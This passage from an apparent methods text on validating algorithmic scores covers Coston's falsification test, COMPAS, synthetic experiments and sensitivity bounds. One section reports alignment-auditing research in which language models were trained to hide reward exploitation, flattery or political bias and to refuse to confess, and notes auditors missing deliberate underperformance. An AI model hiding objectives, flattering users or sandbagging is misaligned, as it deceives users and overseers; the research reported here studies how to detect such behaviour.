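Cancer is also an imperfect control. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* explains that a control for biased recording must share the unmeasured factors that determine whether the main outcome is recorded. A diagnosis of abuse depends partly on a doctor's suspicions about the family, which have little to do with a diagnosis of leukaemia, so the cancer check cannot rule out bias in the abuse diagnoses. The cancer results are too weak to support Vaithianathan's claim, quoted in AUT's news release *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk*, that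 the hospital study was "settling a longstanding debate" about child removal as a proxy for harm.

### Coston's falsification test

A negative control is a test for an association that should be zero, but many unwanted associations cannot be zero. Young people commit more crime than older people, for example, so even a perfect measure of reoffending risk would be related to age. Amanda Coston's *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) therefore sets a less demanding standard, which requires a score to predict its intended outcome better than it predicts something it should not be measuring.

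The procedure has five steps:

1. The analyst names one or more permissible proxies, which are recorded outcomes that can reasonably stand in for the target, and an impermissible one. For a recidivism score, these might be re-arrest and being under 25.
2. The analyst recalibrates the score separately for each outcome. This means using a set of held-out cases to convert each score into a probability of re-arrest and, separately, into a probability of being under 25. Coston uses Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data.
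3. For each person, the analyst calculates how wrong each probability was. One measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.
4. The analyst subtracts the loss for the permissible proxy from the loss for the impermissible one and tests whether the difference tends to be above zero. If it is, the score predicts the permissible proxy better and passes.
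5. If there are several tests, the analyst applies a stricter threshold to limit the chance of a false pass.

Suppose a defendant's score converts to a 60 percent chance of re-arrest and a 25 percent chance of being under 25. The defendant is 40, and police re-arrest them. The loss is −ln 0.60 = 0.51 for re-arrest and −ln 0.75 = 0.29 for age. The age loss minus the re-arrest loss is −0.22, so the score predicted age better for this person.

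When there are several permissible proxies, the analyst ranks all the outcomes for each person from best predicted (1) to worst. With three permissible proxies and one impermissible one, the impermissible proxy's average rank should be 2.5 if the score predicts all four equally well. The score passes if the average is significantly above 2.5.

Recalibration matters because a score can contain information about an outcome without being a sensible probability for it. For example, a model that predicts whether a law student's grades will be above the median has outputs centred on 50 percent, but 93 percent of the applicants in Coston's data are white. Treating an output of 0.60 as the probability that an applicant is white gives a loss of 0.51 for a white applicant. If 98 percent of applicants with that output are white, recalibration reduces the loss to 0.02. Without recalibration, a score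 that separates white from non-white applicants could appear to contain little information about race.

A score passes if it predicts the permissible proxy better than the impermissible one, by a margin that would be unlikely if it really predicted the impermissible one at least as well. Coston treats a failure as inconclusive, since the score may be at fault or the sample may be too small to show a real difference. The p-value can help tell these explanations apart. In this one-sided test, a value near 0.05 may reflect too little data. A value near 1 means the losses were clearly lower on the impermissible proxy, and more data of the same kind would be unlikely to change the result.

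### Law-school admissions

Coston first applied the test to a hypothetical law-school admissions tool. Its model used applicants' undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT entrance test to predict whether their first-year law grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam. The impermissible ones were gender and race, which was recorded as white or non-white.

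| Outcome | AUC |
|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 |
| Cumulative grades | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Race | 0.89 |
| Gender | 0.50 |

The AUC of 0.89 means that a randomly chosen white applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen non-white applicant 89 percent of the time. An applicant with above-median first-year grades scored higher than one with below-median grades only 63 percent of the time, although the model was meant to distinguish these two groups.

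The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7 percent of applicants and the best-predicted for 2.4 percent. It failed the test for race, with a p-value close to 1. Race was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent of applicants.

Coston then tried to remove race from the model through adversarial training. One network learns to predict grades while a second learns to predict the applicant's race from the first network's internal representation. The first network is penalised when the second succeeds. The AUC for race fell from 0.89 to 0.64, and the AUC for first-year grades fell from 0.63 to 0.60, but the model still failed the test for race. Without recalibration, both this model and the original would have passed.

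The data are also missing some records, particularly for non-white applicants. Grades and bar results may depend on which school a student attended, but an admissions office wants to know how an applicant would do at its own school.

### COMPAS

The second application used COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. The permissible proxy was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. Coston used re-arrest only to illustrate the method and did not endorse it as a measure of crime.

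The AUC was 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. These differences are so small that it is hard to tell whether they matter, and the outcomes rank differently on other measures of accuracy.

The test did not show that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts being under 25. The p-value was close to 1, so a small sample probably doesn't explain this result. The test gave the same result for age on a model that Coston trained directly on re-arrest.

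For race, the p-value was 0.0255. Coston was testing two hypotheses and used Holm's procedure, which requires the smaller of the two p-values to be at most 0.05 / 2 = 0.025, so COMPAS failed by 0.0005. If Coston had tested only race, the usual threshold of 0.05 would have applied and COMPAS would have passed on the same data. Analysts therefore need to choose their hypotheses before they see the results, as Coston recommends. When a result is this close to the threshold, the p-value is more informative than whether COMPAS passed.

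### Outcomes that are easier to predict

Comparing losses across outcomes can be seriously misleading, even after recalibration, because some outcomes have low losses simply from being lopsided. If 93 percent of applicants are white, anyone can predict race well by giving every applicant a 93 percent chance of being white.

Coston also measured loss with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. *A relationship between the incremental values of area under the ROC curve* notes that a model with no information, which gives everyone the overall rate π, has a Brier score of π(1 − π). This is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for above-median grades and 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.065 for race. A useless admissions score would therefore appear to predict race much better than it predicts grades.

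The table compares the gap that a useless score would produce with the gap that Coston found. A positive gap counts against the score. For COMPAS, the calculation assumes that 45 percent of defendants were re-arrested, 22 percent were under 25 and 51 percent were Black. These shares are close to those in the public Broward County data.

| Comparison | Gap for a useless score | Gap found |
|---|---|---|
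| Law school: grades and race | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| COMPAS: re-arrest and being under 25 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS: re-arrest and being Black | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Almost all of the law-school gap would exist even if the score were random. This is clearer in another of Coston's results, where the admissions model also failed a test for high family income. Its AUC for income was only 0.54, barely better than chance. About 8 percent of applicants had high family incomes, and the model predicted income better than grades for 92 percent of applicants. A model that gave everyone an 8 percent chance of high income would do the same.

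A fairer comparison is how much the score improves on a useless one. The scaled Brier score measures this:

scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / (π(1 − π))

For a recalibrated score, this improvement is roughly the square of the score's correlation with the outcome. The correlations that Coston reports for COMPAS imply an improvement of about 13 percent for re-arrest, 9 percent for being Black and 6 percent for being under 25. By this measure, COMPAS does predict re-arrest better than it predicts whether a defendant is under 25, and the test failed mostly because fewer defendants are under 25 than are re-arrested.

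The concern about race in the original admissions model remains after this correction. Race has by far the highest AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, and it also has the highest correlation with the score. The result after adversarial training is less clear, because the AUC for race was about the same as for passing the bar and slightly higher than for grades, but its correlation with the score was the lowest of the four. The failed test is therefore not good evidence that the model still mainly measured race after the training.

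Scaling does not make every comparison fair, because outcomes also differ in how predictable they are. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives the example of three groups where half of each group experiences an event. If everyone's true risk is 50 percent, predictions that match the true risks have an expected Brier score of 0.25. The expected score is about 0.17 if the risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and 0 if every risk is either 0 or 100 percent. Even the best possible risk score might predict a defendant's age better than re-arrest, because age is already fixed on the day of the hearing, while re-arrest depends on events over the next two years.

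Coston wanted to know whether COMPAS measures any risk beyond age. A more direct test is whether the score still predicts re-arrest among defendants of the same age. If 22-year-olds with high scores are re-arrested more often than 22-year-olds with low scores, the score reflects more than age, even if it also predicts well who is under 25. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) uses a similar check on overlapping survey measures, testing whether each adds information that the others lack.

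### Who decides what is impermissible

The test requires deciding what a score should not measure, and age is a difficult case. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) notes that violent crime peaks at around age 21, so a valid measure of risk should be related to age. But courts regard young people as less culpable, which can be a reason for a lighter sentence.

Stevenson and Slobogin's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* estimates that age accounts for roughly 60 percent of the COMPAS score for violent recidivism, which is not the score Coston tested. A judge who doesn't know this may treat a high score as evidence of a dangerous character when it mostly reflects the defendant's youth. Stevenson and Slobogin argue that sentencing authorities should be told how much weight age carries. Their objection would apply even if the score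 predicted violence accurately.

Coston's test covers only what the score predicts, not whether a tool may use age as an input. The label "impermissible" can still make it hard to tell a measurement error from a legal or moral objection. A relationship with age may be accurate but unfair to use at sentencing, while a relationship with the amount of policing in a neighbourhood makes the score a worse measure of crime. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) proposes a structured protocol for deliberating about validity, which could help an agency settle such choices before testing.

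### When the permissible proxy is wrong

A score can also pass because the permissible proxy is a poor measure of the target. Coston acknowledges that a model may predict re-arrest better than race or age even if re-arrest is a bad measure of crime. In the two-neighbourhood example, an oracle that predicted re-arrest perfectly would pass against age, race, gender and even neighbourhood, yet it would miss more than half of the people who reoffend.

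Using several permissible proxies helps only if their errors differ. Re-arrest, a new charge and reconviction all depend on police action, so a score could predict all three better than age does and still mainly track policing. Label errors in the COMPAS data make this worse. The data also exclude people whom judges detained, although courts use such scores to decide whom to detain. A score that passes the test among released defendants might fail it among detained ones.

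When a model fails the test, Coston advises developers to reconsider the choice of target and data instead of adjusting the model until it passes. Repeated adjustment would also make the test less severe, because a developer who tries enough versions will eventually find one that passes by chance.

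## Synthetic experiments in which the truth is known

Applying Coston's falsification test to a score known to be useless exposed a flaw in the test. Synthetic experiments extend this idea. Researchers create data or cases, set the true target values themselves, and then compare a method's results with those values.

Such an experiment gives the exact size of a method's errors, which real data on medical need or reoffending cannot do. But the researchers also decide how errors enter the data, and real errors may arise differently. There are four main designs:

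| Design | What the researchers know | What they assume | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully simulated data | Every true value and every error | The whole process that produces the data | Whether a method works when its assumptions hold, and how badly it fails when they do not |
| Real data with added errors | Which labels they changed, and how | The original labels are correct and the added errors resemble real ones | How errors of that kind affect a method on realistic data |
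| Constructed cases | The right answer to each case | The rule that makes an answer right | Whether a system meets a minimum standard |
| AI models with a planted property | One property that they trained into the model | Planted properties are about as hard to find as natural ones | How often an auditing method finds such a property |

### Planning a simulation study

A simulation study requires six decisions, which researchers should make before seeing any results. Suppose the benefits agency wants to test the three-measure formula, which estimates the share of fraudulent claims from the agreement among two classifiers and a caseworker.

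1. **Aims.** The agency wants to know whether the formula estimates fraud better than a simple majority vote.
2. **Data-generating process.** These are the rules by which a computer creates the data. Here it creates 10,000 claims, makes 20 percent of them fraudulent, and draws reports from three measures with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a true negative rate of 0.9.
3. **Quantity estimated.** This is the share of fraudulent claims, whose correct value is 20 percent. An agency more concerned with individual claimants might choose the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent.
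4. **Methods.** The agency applies the formula and the majority vote to the same reports, without the true values.
5. **Performance measures.** These include the average error, the spread of the estimates, and how often a 95 percent interval contains the correct value. The agency should also count the data sets for which a method gives no answer.
6. **Number of repetitions.** One simulated data set may be unusual, so the computer creates many. If intervals contain the correct value 95 percent of the time, 1,000 repetitions will measure that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, and 100 repetitions to within about 4.3.

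The data-generating process can determine which method looks better. The table shows the value each method approaches as the number of claims grows. In the rows with shared errors, the two classifiers have a covariance of 0.03 within each class, as in the earlier fraud example.

| True share of fraud | Errors | Three-measure formula | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Independent | 20.0% | 20.2% |
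| 20% | Shared by the classifiers | 23.1% | 21.7% |
| 5% | Independent | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| 5% | Shared by the classifiers | 9.7% | 9.3% |

If 20 percent of claims are fraudulent and errors are independent, both methods give estimates close to the true rate. The majority vote is accurate there only because its missed frauds and false alarms nearly cancel out, and its estimate is much too high when 5 percent of claims are fraudulent. An agency that simulated only independent errors would therefore choose the formula. It would not discover that the formula does slightly worse than the vote when the classifiers share errors, or that both methods can give estimates nearly twice the true rate. Studies of diagnostic tests vary such conditions to find problems like these.

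### A fairness rule that worked by construction

In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) describes a fully simulated loan experiment, first published with four colleagues in 2023. In it, women are as creditworthy as men, but bank clerks are stricter with women about repayment deadlines, so women's repayment records look worse.

Each of 100,000 applicants has a sex, A (1 for women and 0 for men), a salary, R, and a city zone, Q. Salary and zone are unrelated to sex. With fixed weights a and b, they determine the applicant's creditworthiness:

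S = aR − bQ + noise

The bank's records depend on a second score, which is lower by β for every woman:

P = S − βA + noise

Applicants are truly creditworthy if S is above a cut-off, and have a good repayment record if P is above the same cut-off. The researchers trained a model on two-thirds of the records, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for values of β from 0 to 9.

As β rose, the model's decisions became less accurate and more unfair to women. Adjusting the decisions to equalise error rates between men and women did not solve the problem, because the researchers calculated those rates from the biased records, as a real bank would have to. Hiding the applicants' sex from the model removed the disparities on every fairness measure in the study, as did accepting the same share of men and women.

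Equal acceptance worked because the bias lowered every woman's score by the same amount. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are creditworthy, and the true scores rank them correctly. Lowering every woman's score by ten points doesn't change the women's order, so a bank that accepts the top 50 applicants of each sex still chooses exactly the creditworthy ones.

Now suppose the records understate the creditworthiness of low-paid women and overstate that of well-paid women. Ten well-paid women who would default might then rank above ten low-paid women who would repay. If the bank again accepts the top 50 of each sex, the acceptance rates are equal, but the bank rejects ten creditworthy women and no creditworthy men.

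Baumann and colleagues ran a second simulation with this kind of bias, lowering the recorded scores of women with below-median salaries and raising those of other women. Equal acceptance still produced equal acceptance rates, as it must, but had little effect on the other disparities. They concluded that it had worked earlier only because the bias was coded as a uniform linear shift.

Hiding applicants' sex worked in both versions, but this result also depended on the design, in which salary and zone were accurate and unrelated to sex. In a related simulation of college admissions, the test scores understated one group's ability. Hiding group membership then created disparities because the model could no longer correct for this error.

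The cut-off for counting an applicant as truly creditworthy is the average recorded score, which falls as β rises. More applicants therefore count as truly creditworthy when the records are more biased, although a clerk's strictness should not affect who is creditworthy. This cut-off prevents one group from having almost entirely good or bad records, but the results for different values of β then describe slightly different populations.

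### Adding errors to real labels

Researchers can start with real data and corrupt the labels instead of inventing a whole population. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) did this with 30,000 face images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Each image came with outlines of its parts. The researchers left the men's outlines unchanged, shrank a chosen share of the women's, and trained a model to draw outlines for new images.

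They scored each drawing by the area it shared with the reference outline, divided by the area that either covered. If a correct outline encloses 100 squares and a shrunken one inside it encloses 80, the score is 80 percent. The gap is the men's average score minus the women's:

| Women's outlines corrupted | Gap measured with the corrupted outlines | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
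| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

An auditor who had only the corrupted outlines would conclude that the model had become slightly fairer, when the true gap had tripled. This is probably because the model learned the error. At 50 percent corruption, its outlines of women were still fairly accurate, so its score fell whenever a correct outline was compared with a shrunken reference. At 75 percent, more of its outlines were too small, so they matched the corrupted references better and the correct ones worse.

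The team also tested an audit that needs no correct labels on the same data. The audit trains a model on part of the data, applies it to the rest, and flags places where a confident prediction differs from the label. As corruption of the women's outlines rose from 0 to 25 and then 50 percent, the flagged share for women rose from 3.1 to 9.3 and 15.0 percent, while the share for men stayed close to 3 percent. The audit also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small.

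But when the researchers corrupted all the women's outlines instead of half, the audit's measure of how much too small the outlines were fell from 6.1 to 2.9 percent, because a model trained only on shrunken outlines tends to reproduce them. A weak signal from this audit can therefore mean either that the labels are good or that almost all of them are wrong in the same way.

The audit also did less well with errors that people had made. One set of cell images came with two styles of annotation, one tight and one loose. When the researchers assigned the loose style to one group of images, the flagged share for that group barely changed, from 10.1 to 9.9 percent. In a set of skin images, before the researchers had added any errors, the audit flagged 27.2 percent for patients with darker skin and 13.9 percent for those with lighter skin. Worse labels could explain this difference, but so could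 images that are harder to outline.

This design depends on the original labels being correct, which is a reasonable assumption for faces, since anyone can check the outline against the photograph, but much less reasonable for crime. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, added errors to seven data sets, including the COMPAS data on defendants in Florida. They changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for a disadvantaged group in the training data, left the test data unchanged, and trained each model ten times. They concluded that biased labels can do far more harm than having too few members of a group in the training data.

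For COMPAS, the supposedly unbiased test labels record re-arrest. In the two-neighbourhood example, a method that undid every added error would only recover the original arrest records, which wrongly make one neighbourhood look twice as dangerous as the other. The added errors also only turn people with no re-arrest into reoffenders, whereas many of the real errors are crimes that never led to an arrest. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding errors to re-arrest data, but it cannot measure the errors already there.

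### Résumés with a known better candidate

Employers testing a hiring tool rarely know how rejected applicants would have performed. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) partly solved this problem in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* by constructing pairs of résumés in which one candidate is clearly better.

They collected 186 job advertisements and, for each, used language models to list the required and preferred qualifications and write a résumé that met exactly the required ones. They made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. The better candidate in each pair has all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more.

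Nine language models from 2024 and 2025 compared the candidates and could decline to choose. The table shows how often five of these models picked the better candidate. The first figure in each cell is for résumés written by Claude, and the second is for those written by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87%, 93% | 99%, 99% |
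| GPT-5 | 83%, 90% | 98%, 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82%, 88% | 98%, 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50%, 59% | 86%, 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44%, 50% | 76%, 88% |

Most of the nine models made the great majority of their mistakes by failing to choose a candidate. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the worse candidate in 65 percent of its errors.

The researchers also constructed pairs with identical qualifications but different wording, and with names or awards that suggested different races or genders. The correct response to these pairs was to decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, the rate at which models declined ranged from 18 percent of pairs (Llama 3.1 8B) to 99 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro). When the researchers required a choice, the models tended to pick White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

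The test needs both equal and unequal pairs, because a tool that never chose anyone would be right about every equal pair and wrong about every unequal one. Llama 3.3 70B showed a weaker form of this pattern. On software engineering jobs, it was right about 96 percent of the equal pairs but only 72 percent of the unequal ones.

The accuracy of the answers depends on how well the pairs were constructed. The team checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four that contained minor errors, such as a skill that had changed in the summary but nowhere else. The rule also assumes that everything in the advertisement matters for the job. It cannot rank an applicant with a degree against one with more experience, which is the sort of choice recruiters often face.

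Castleman and colleagues therefore describe success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for validity. Preferring a candidate with strictly fewer relevant qualifications is a mistake regardless of how the candidates later perform, but a model that never makes this mistake might still be poor at predicting who will do the work well. The models' share of correct choices was also nine percentage points lower, on average, with real résumés from Reddit.

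### Language models with planted behaviours

The target can also be a property of an AI system, such as a hidden tendency to mislead its users. Auditors have no list of the hidden tendencies of ordinary models, so they cannot easily tell how many they miss. Researchers therefore train a model to have a particular tendency and ask auditors to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). This shows that people can find a hidden objective without being told what to look for, but it gives only a rough idea of how often they would succeed. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes in four attempts would be compatible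 with any chance from about 19 to 99 percent.

Teams of people are also hard to find, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, the small 2025 model Claude Haiku 4.5. They created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from fictional documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The investigator audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

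The investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. This rose to 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, in which another model writes many different openings for a text and the model under investigation continues them.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the models not to confess it. When models had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the best tool led to success in 86.6 percent of runs. When models had learned it from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A team that tested only the first kind of model would have greatly overestimated how well the tool works.

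Nobody knows which kind is more like a model that develops a bad tendency by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because such narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model. They also describe a 2025 exercise in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that deliberately performed below their ability.

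The 56 models may have had other odd tendencies before the training, so an investigator who found a real problem could still fail the test. The investigator also knew that every model had a planted behaviour. The success rates therefore resemble a true positive rate, and the experiment provides no true negative rate. An auditor who always reports a problem would never miss a faulty model but would be useless in practice. The gap is serious because some tools led models to admit to faults they did not have.

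### From synthetic data to real decisions

Someone who recommends a method because it worked in a synthetic experiment relies on four premises:

1. The method gave accurate answers on the synthetic data.
2. Real errors arise in the same way as the synthetic ones, in every respect that affects the method.
3. Real conditions, such as the prevalence of the target and the amount of error, lie within the range that the researchers tested.
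4. Each real case has a true value, as each synthetic case does.

The experiment directly supports only the claim about synthetic data. Researchers can become nearly certain of that claim by checking their code and running enough repetitions.

The claim that real errors arise in the same way is usually the weakest. Guerdan and colleagues point out that a synthetic evaluation has to assume a particular model of the errors, and that researchers often design the data to highlight the problem their method addresses. This can make them overconfident. In the lending simulation, equal acceptance removed every disparity until the researchers changed one line of the code that described the bias. Egami and Shin's intervals were also less reliable on real complaints from China than in simulations that met the method's assumptions.

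A method can also fail because real conditions are more extreme than the tested ones. If Parikh and colleagues had stopped at 50 percent corruption, their audit would have appeared to give a stronger warning whenever the labels got worse. An analyst studying re-arrest cannot look up where the real data lie on such a scale, because nobody has recorded the amount of error.

Because a simulation assigns a true value to every case, it is easy to overlook the assumption that every real case has one. If an agency's definition of neglect doesn't settle whether some real cases count as neglect, accuracy in the simulation has no clear meaning for those cases.

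A synthetic experiment can support a firmer conclusion when a method fails than when it succeeds. If a method gives wrong answers on data that meet all its assumptions, those assumptions are not enough to make it work, unless the code has a mistake or the sample is too small. An unrealistic simulation cannot explain the failure. Simulation is therefore a good way to reject methods before they affect anyone.

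A method's failure on synthetic data that break its assumptions is weaker evidence against it than failure on data that satisfy them. The three-measure formula gives the wrong prevalence when two classifiers share errors, but this matters to the benefits agency only if its own classifiers share errors. The simulation shows how large the error in prevalence would be, but the agency needs other evidence to judge how likely that error is.

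### Making the test harder to pass

One remedy is to test a method on several data-generating processes that differ in how errors arise. Castleman and colleagues generated their résumés with two language models. When candidates differed by two qualifications, GPT-4o mini chose correctly in 90 percent of the pairs written by Gemini but only 74 percent of those written by Claude, so either figure alone would have been misleading.

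The processes need to differ in ways that matter to the method. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) simulates loans, as Baumann's work does, and likewise represents measurement error as noise plus an offset for each group. A fairness rule that worked in both simulations would have passed much the same test twice. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates loan applications through the behaviour of individual agents. Success in this simulation too would be better evidence, for the same reason that varied sources provide better convergent evidence than similar ones.

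If a method works under some processes and fails under others, the average result would be misleading because it depends on which processes the researchers happened to include. They should report the worst result and describe the process that produced it. Users can then ask a narrower question, such as whether clerks treat low-paid and well-paid women differently.

Another remedy is to let critics choose the process. A method's developers tend to think of the errors they designed it to handle. Defence lawyers may know of other errors in arrest records, and caseworkers may know which injuries rarely reach a child's file. The hidden-objective audit separated roles similarly, since the teams that searched for the objective had not planted it. Critics could invent a process under which every method fails, so both sides should first agree on what counts as plausible, then settle the process before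 anyone sees the results.

Researchers can also check that simulated data resemble real data. A bank could compare salaries, repayment rates and the relationships between them in both datasets, and reject a simulation that doesn't match. This can expose a careless simulation, but it cannot show that the simulated error in the target is realistic.

The lending simulation demonstrates why. Suppose that women's true creditworthiness is lower by γ, perhaps because of past discrimination, and that clerks' strictness lowers the recorded score by a further β. If S₀ is what the creditworthiness score would be without any difference between the sexes, the recorded score is:

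P = S₀ − (γ + β)A + noise

The records depend only on the sum of γ and β. A simulation with γ = 3 and β = 0 produces the same pattern of salaries, zones and repayment records as one with γ = 0 and β = 3. If one matches the bank's real data perfectly, so does the other. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which uses the same kind of simulation, combines γ and β into a single parameter for this reason.

The choice between the two explanations still matters to applicants. If the whole difference comes from the clerks, accepting equal shares of men and women corrects an error in the records. If it comes from real differences in the ability to repay, the same rule leads the bank to lend to some women who will default or to reject some men who would have repaid. There may be good moral reasons to accept these outcomes, but the bank would no longer be correcting a measurement error. To find out which explanation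 is right, the bank would need evidence from outside these records, such as how many days late men and women were when clerks marked their payments as missed.

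## Sensitivity analysis of measurement assumptions

The bank in the lending example cannot tell from its records how much of the gap between men and women comes from strict clerks, but it can calculate how strict the clerks would have to be to change its conclusion about a lending rule. This is a sensitivity analysis, a calculation of how a conclusion changes when an untestable assumption is wrong by specified amounts.

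### Rosenbaum's parameter for hidden confounding

The method comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments and decisions. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed one of the method's best-known forms for studies without randomly assigned treatments.

Suppose researchers want to know whether jail before trial causes people to lose their jobs. They match each detained defendant with a released one of the same age, charge and criminal record. In 100 of the pairs, exactly one person loses a job, and in 70 of those it is the detained person. If both people in each pair had been equally likely to be detained, and detention had no effect on work, the probability of 70 or more would be about 4 in 100,000.

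But judges may have tended to detain people whose work was already insecure, and the records don't show job security. Rosenbaum's parameter, Γ, limits the effect of such hidden factors: the odds of detention for one member of a pair can be at most Γ times the odds for the other. In the worst case, the person who was going to lose a job anyway always has the higher odds, so the chance that this person is the detained one is Γ / (1 + Γ).

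| Γ | Highest chance that the person who loses a job is the detained one | Highest probability of a split of 70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.004% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 2.5% |
| 1.6 | 61.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 28% |

The evidence that detention causes job loss is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level when Γ reaches about 1.6, the tipping point. Readers can still rely on the study if they believe insecure work could raise the odds of detention by half at most, but not if they believe it could double them.

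A sensitivity analysis of a measurement assumption has the same form:

1. The analyst chooses a parameter for the size of the violation, with one value meaning that the assumption holds.
2. For each value of the parameter, the analyst calculates every conclusion that fits the data.
3. The analyst reports the tipping point, which is the smallest violation that could reverse the conclusion.

The resulting range is an identified set, not a confidence interval, so a larger sample would not remove it. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) gives a range of 5.2 to 24.4 percent for the accuracy of a retrieval system for rare diseases, because one way of cleaning the test data removes too much and another too little. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty, giving the upper end alone an interval of 17.1 to 33.0 percent.

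### Bounds when some reoffenders escape arrest

Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell apply the idea to re-arrest in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. Their parameter, α, is the share of a group who are "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended but whom police did not re-arrest.

To keep the algebra short, they assume that police never arrest anyone who has not reoffended, and that police re-arrest every Black defendant who reoffends, so that only white defendants can be hidden recidivists. They call both assumptions implausible in practice. The second need not be taken literally, because α can also stand for the additional hidden recidivism among white defendants compared with Black ones.

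The records divide white defendants into four groups, whose shares add up to one:

| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Not re-arrested | p₀₀ | p₀₁ |
| Re-arrested | p₁₀ | p₁₁ |

Let α₀ be the share of white defendants who are hidden recidivists with low scores, and α₁ the share who are hidden recidivists with high scores, so that α = α₀ + α₁. These people belong in the bottom row of the table, but the records put them in the top row. Moving them gives the true values of three common measures.

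The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend that have a high score:

FPR\* = (p₀₁ − α₁) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders that have a low score:

FNR\* = (p₁₀ + α₀) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with high scores that reoffend:

PPV\* = (p₁₁ + α₁) / (p₀₁ + p₁₁)

Once the analyst fixes α, the only unknown is how the hidden recidivists divide between low and high scores. If α is no larger than p₀₀ or p₀₁, they could all have low scores or all have high ones. Substituting these two extremes gives the bounds:

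(p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ FPR\* ≤ p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

p₁₀ / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ FNR\* ≤ (p₁₀ + α) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

p₁₁ / (p₀₁ + p₁₁) ≤ PPV\* ≤ (p₁₁ + α) / (p₀₁ + p₁₁)

The width of these bounds comes from not knowing which labels are wrong. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) also distinguishes between how many labels are wrong and which ones are wrong when language models produce the labels. The effect of the errors on a result depends on both the error rate and whether the mislabelled cases differ from the correctly labelled ones.

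### COMPAS and racial disparity

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS made different errors for Black and white defendants in Broward County. Among people whom police did not re-arrest, 23 percent of white defendants and 45 percent of Black defendants had high scores. Among people whom police did re-arrest, 48 percent of white defendants and 28 percent of Black defendants had low scores.

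Police re-arrested about 39 percent of the white defendants and 51 percent of the Black defendants. Setting α to 0.12 therefore describes a world in which both groups reoffend at the same rate and the whole difference in re-arrest comes from white reoffenders whom the police missed. The table shows what this would mean for 1,000 white defendants, 120 of them hidden recidivists:

| | As recorded | All 120 had low scores | The 120 had the same mix of scores as re-arrested people | All 120 had high scores |
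|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, high score | 203 | 203 | 265 | 323 |
| Reoffended, low score | 187 | 307 | 245 | 187 |
| Did not reoffend, high score | 140 | 140 | 78 | 20 |
| Did not reoffend, low score | 470 | 350 | 412 | 470 |
| False positive rate | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| False negative rate | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

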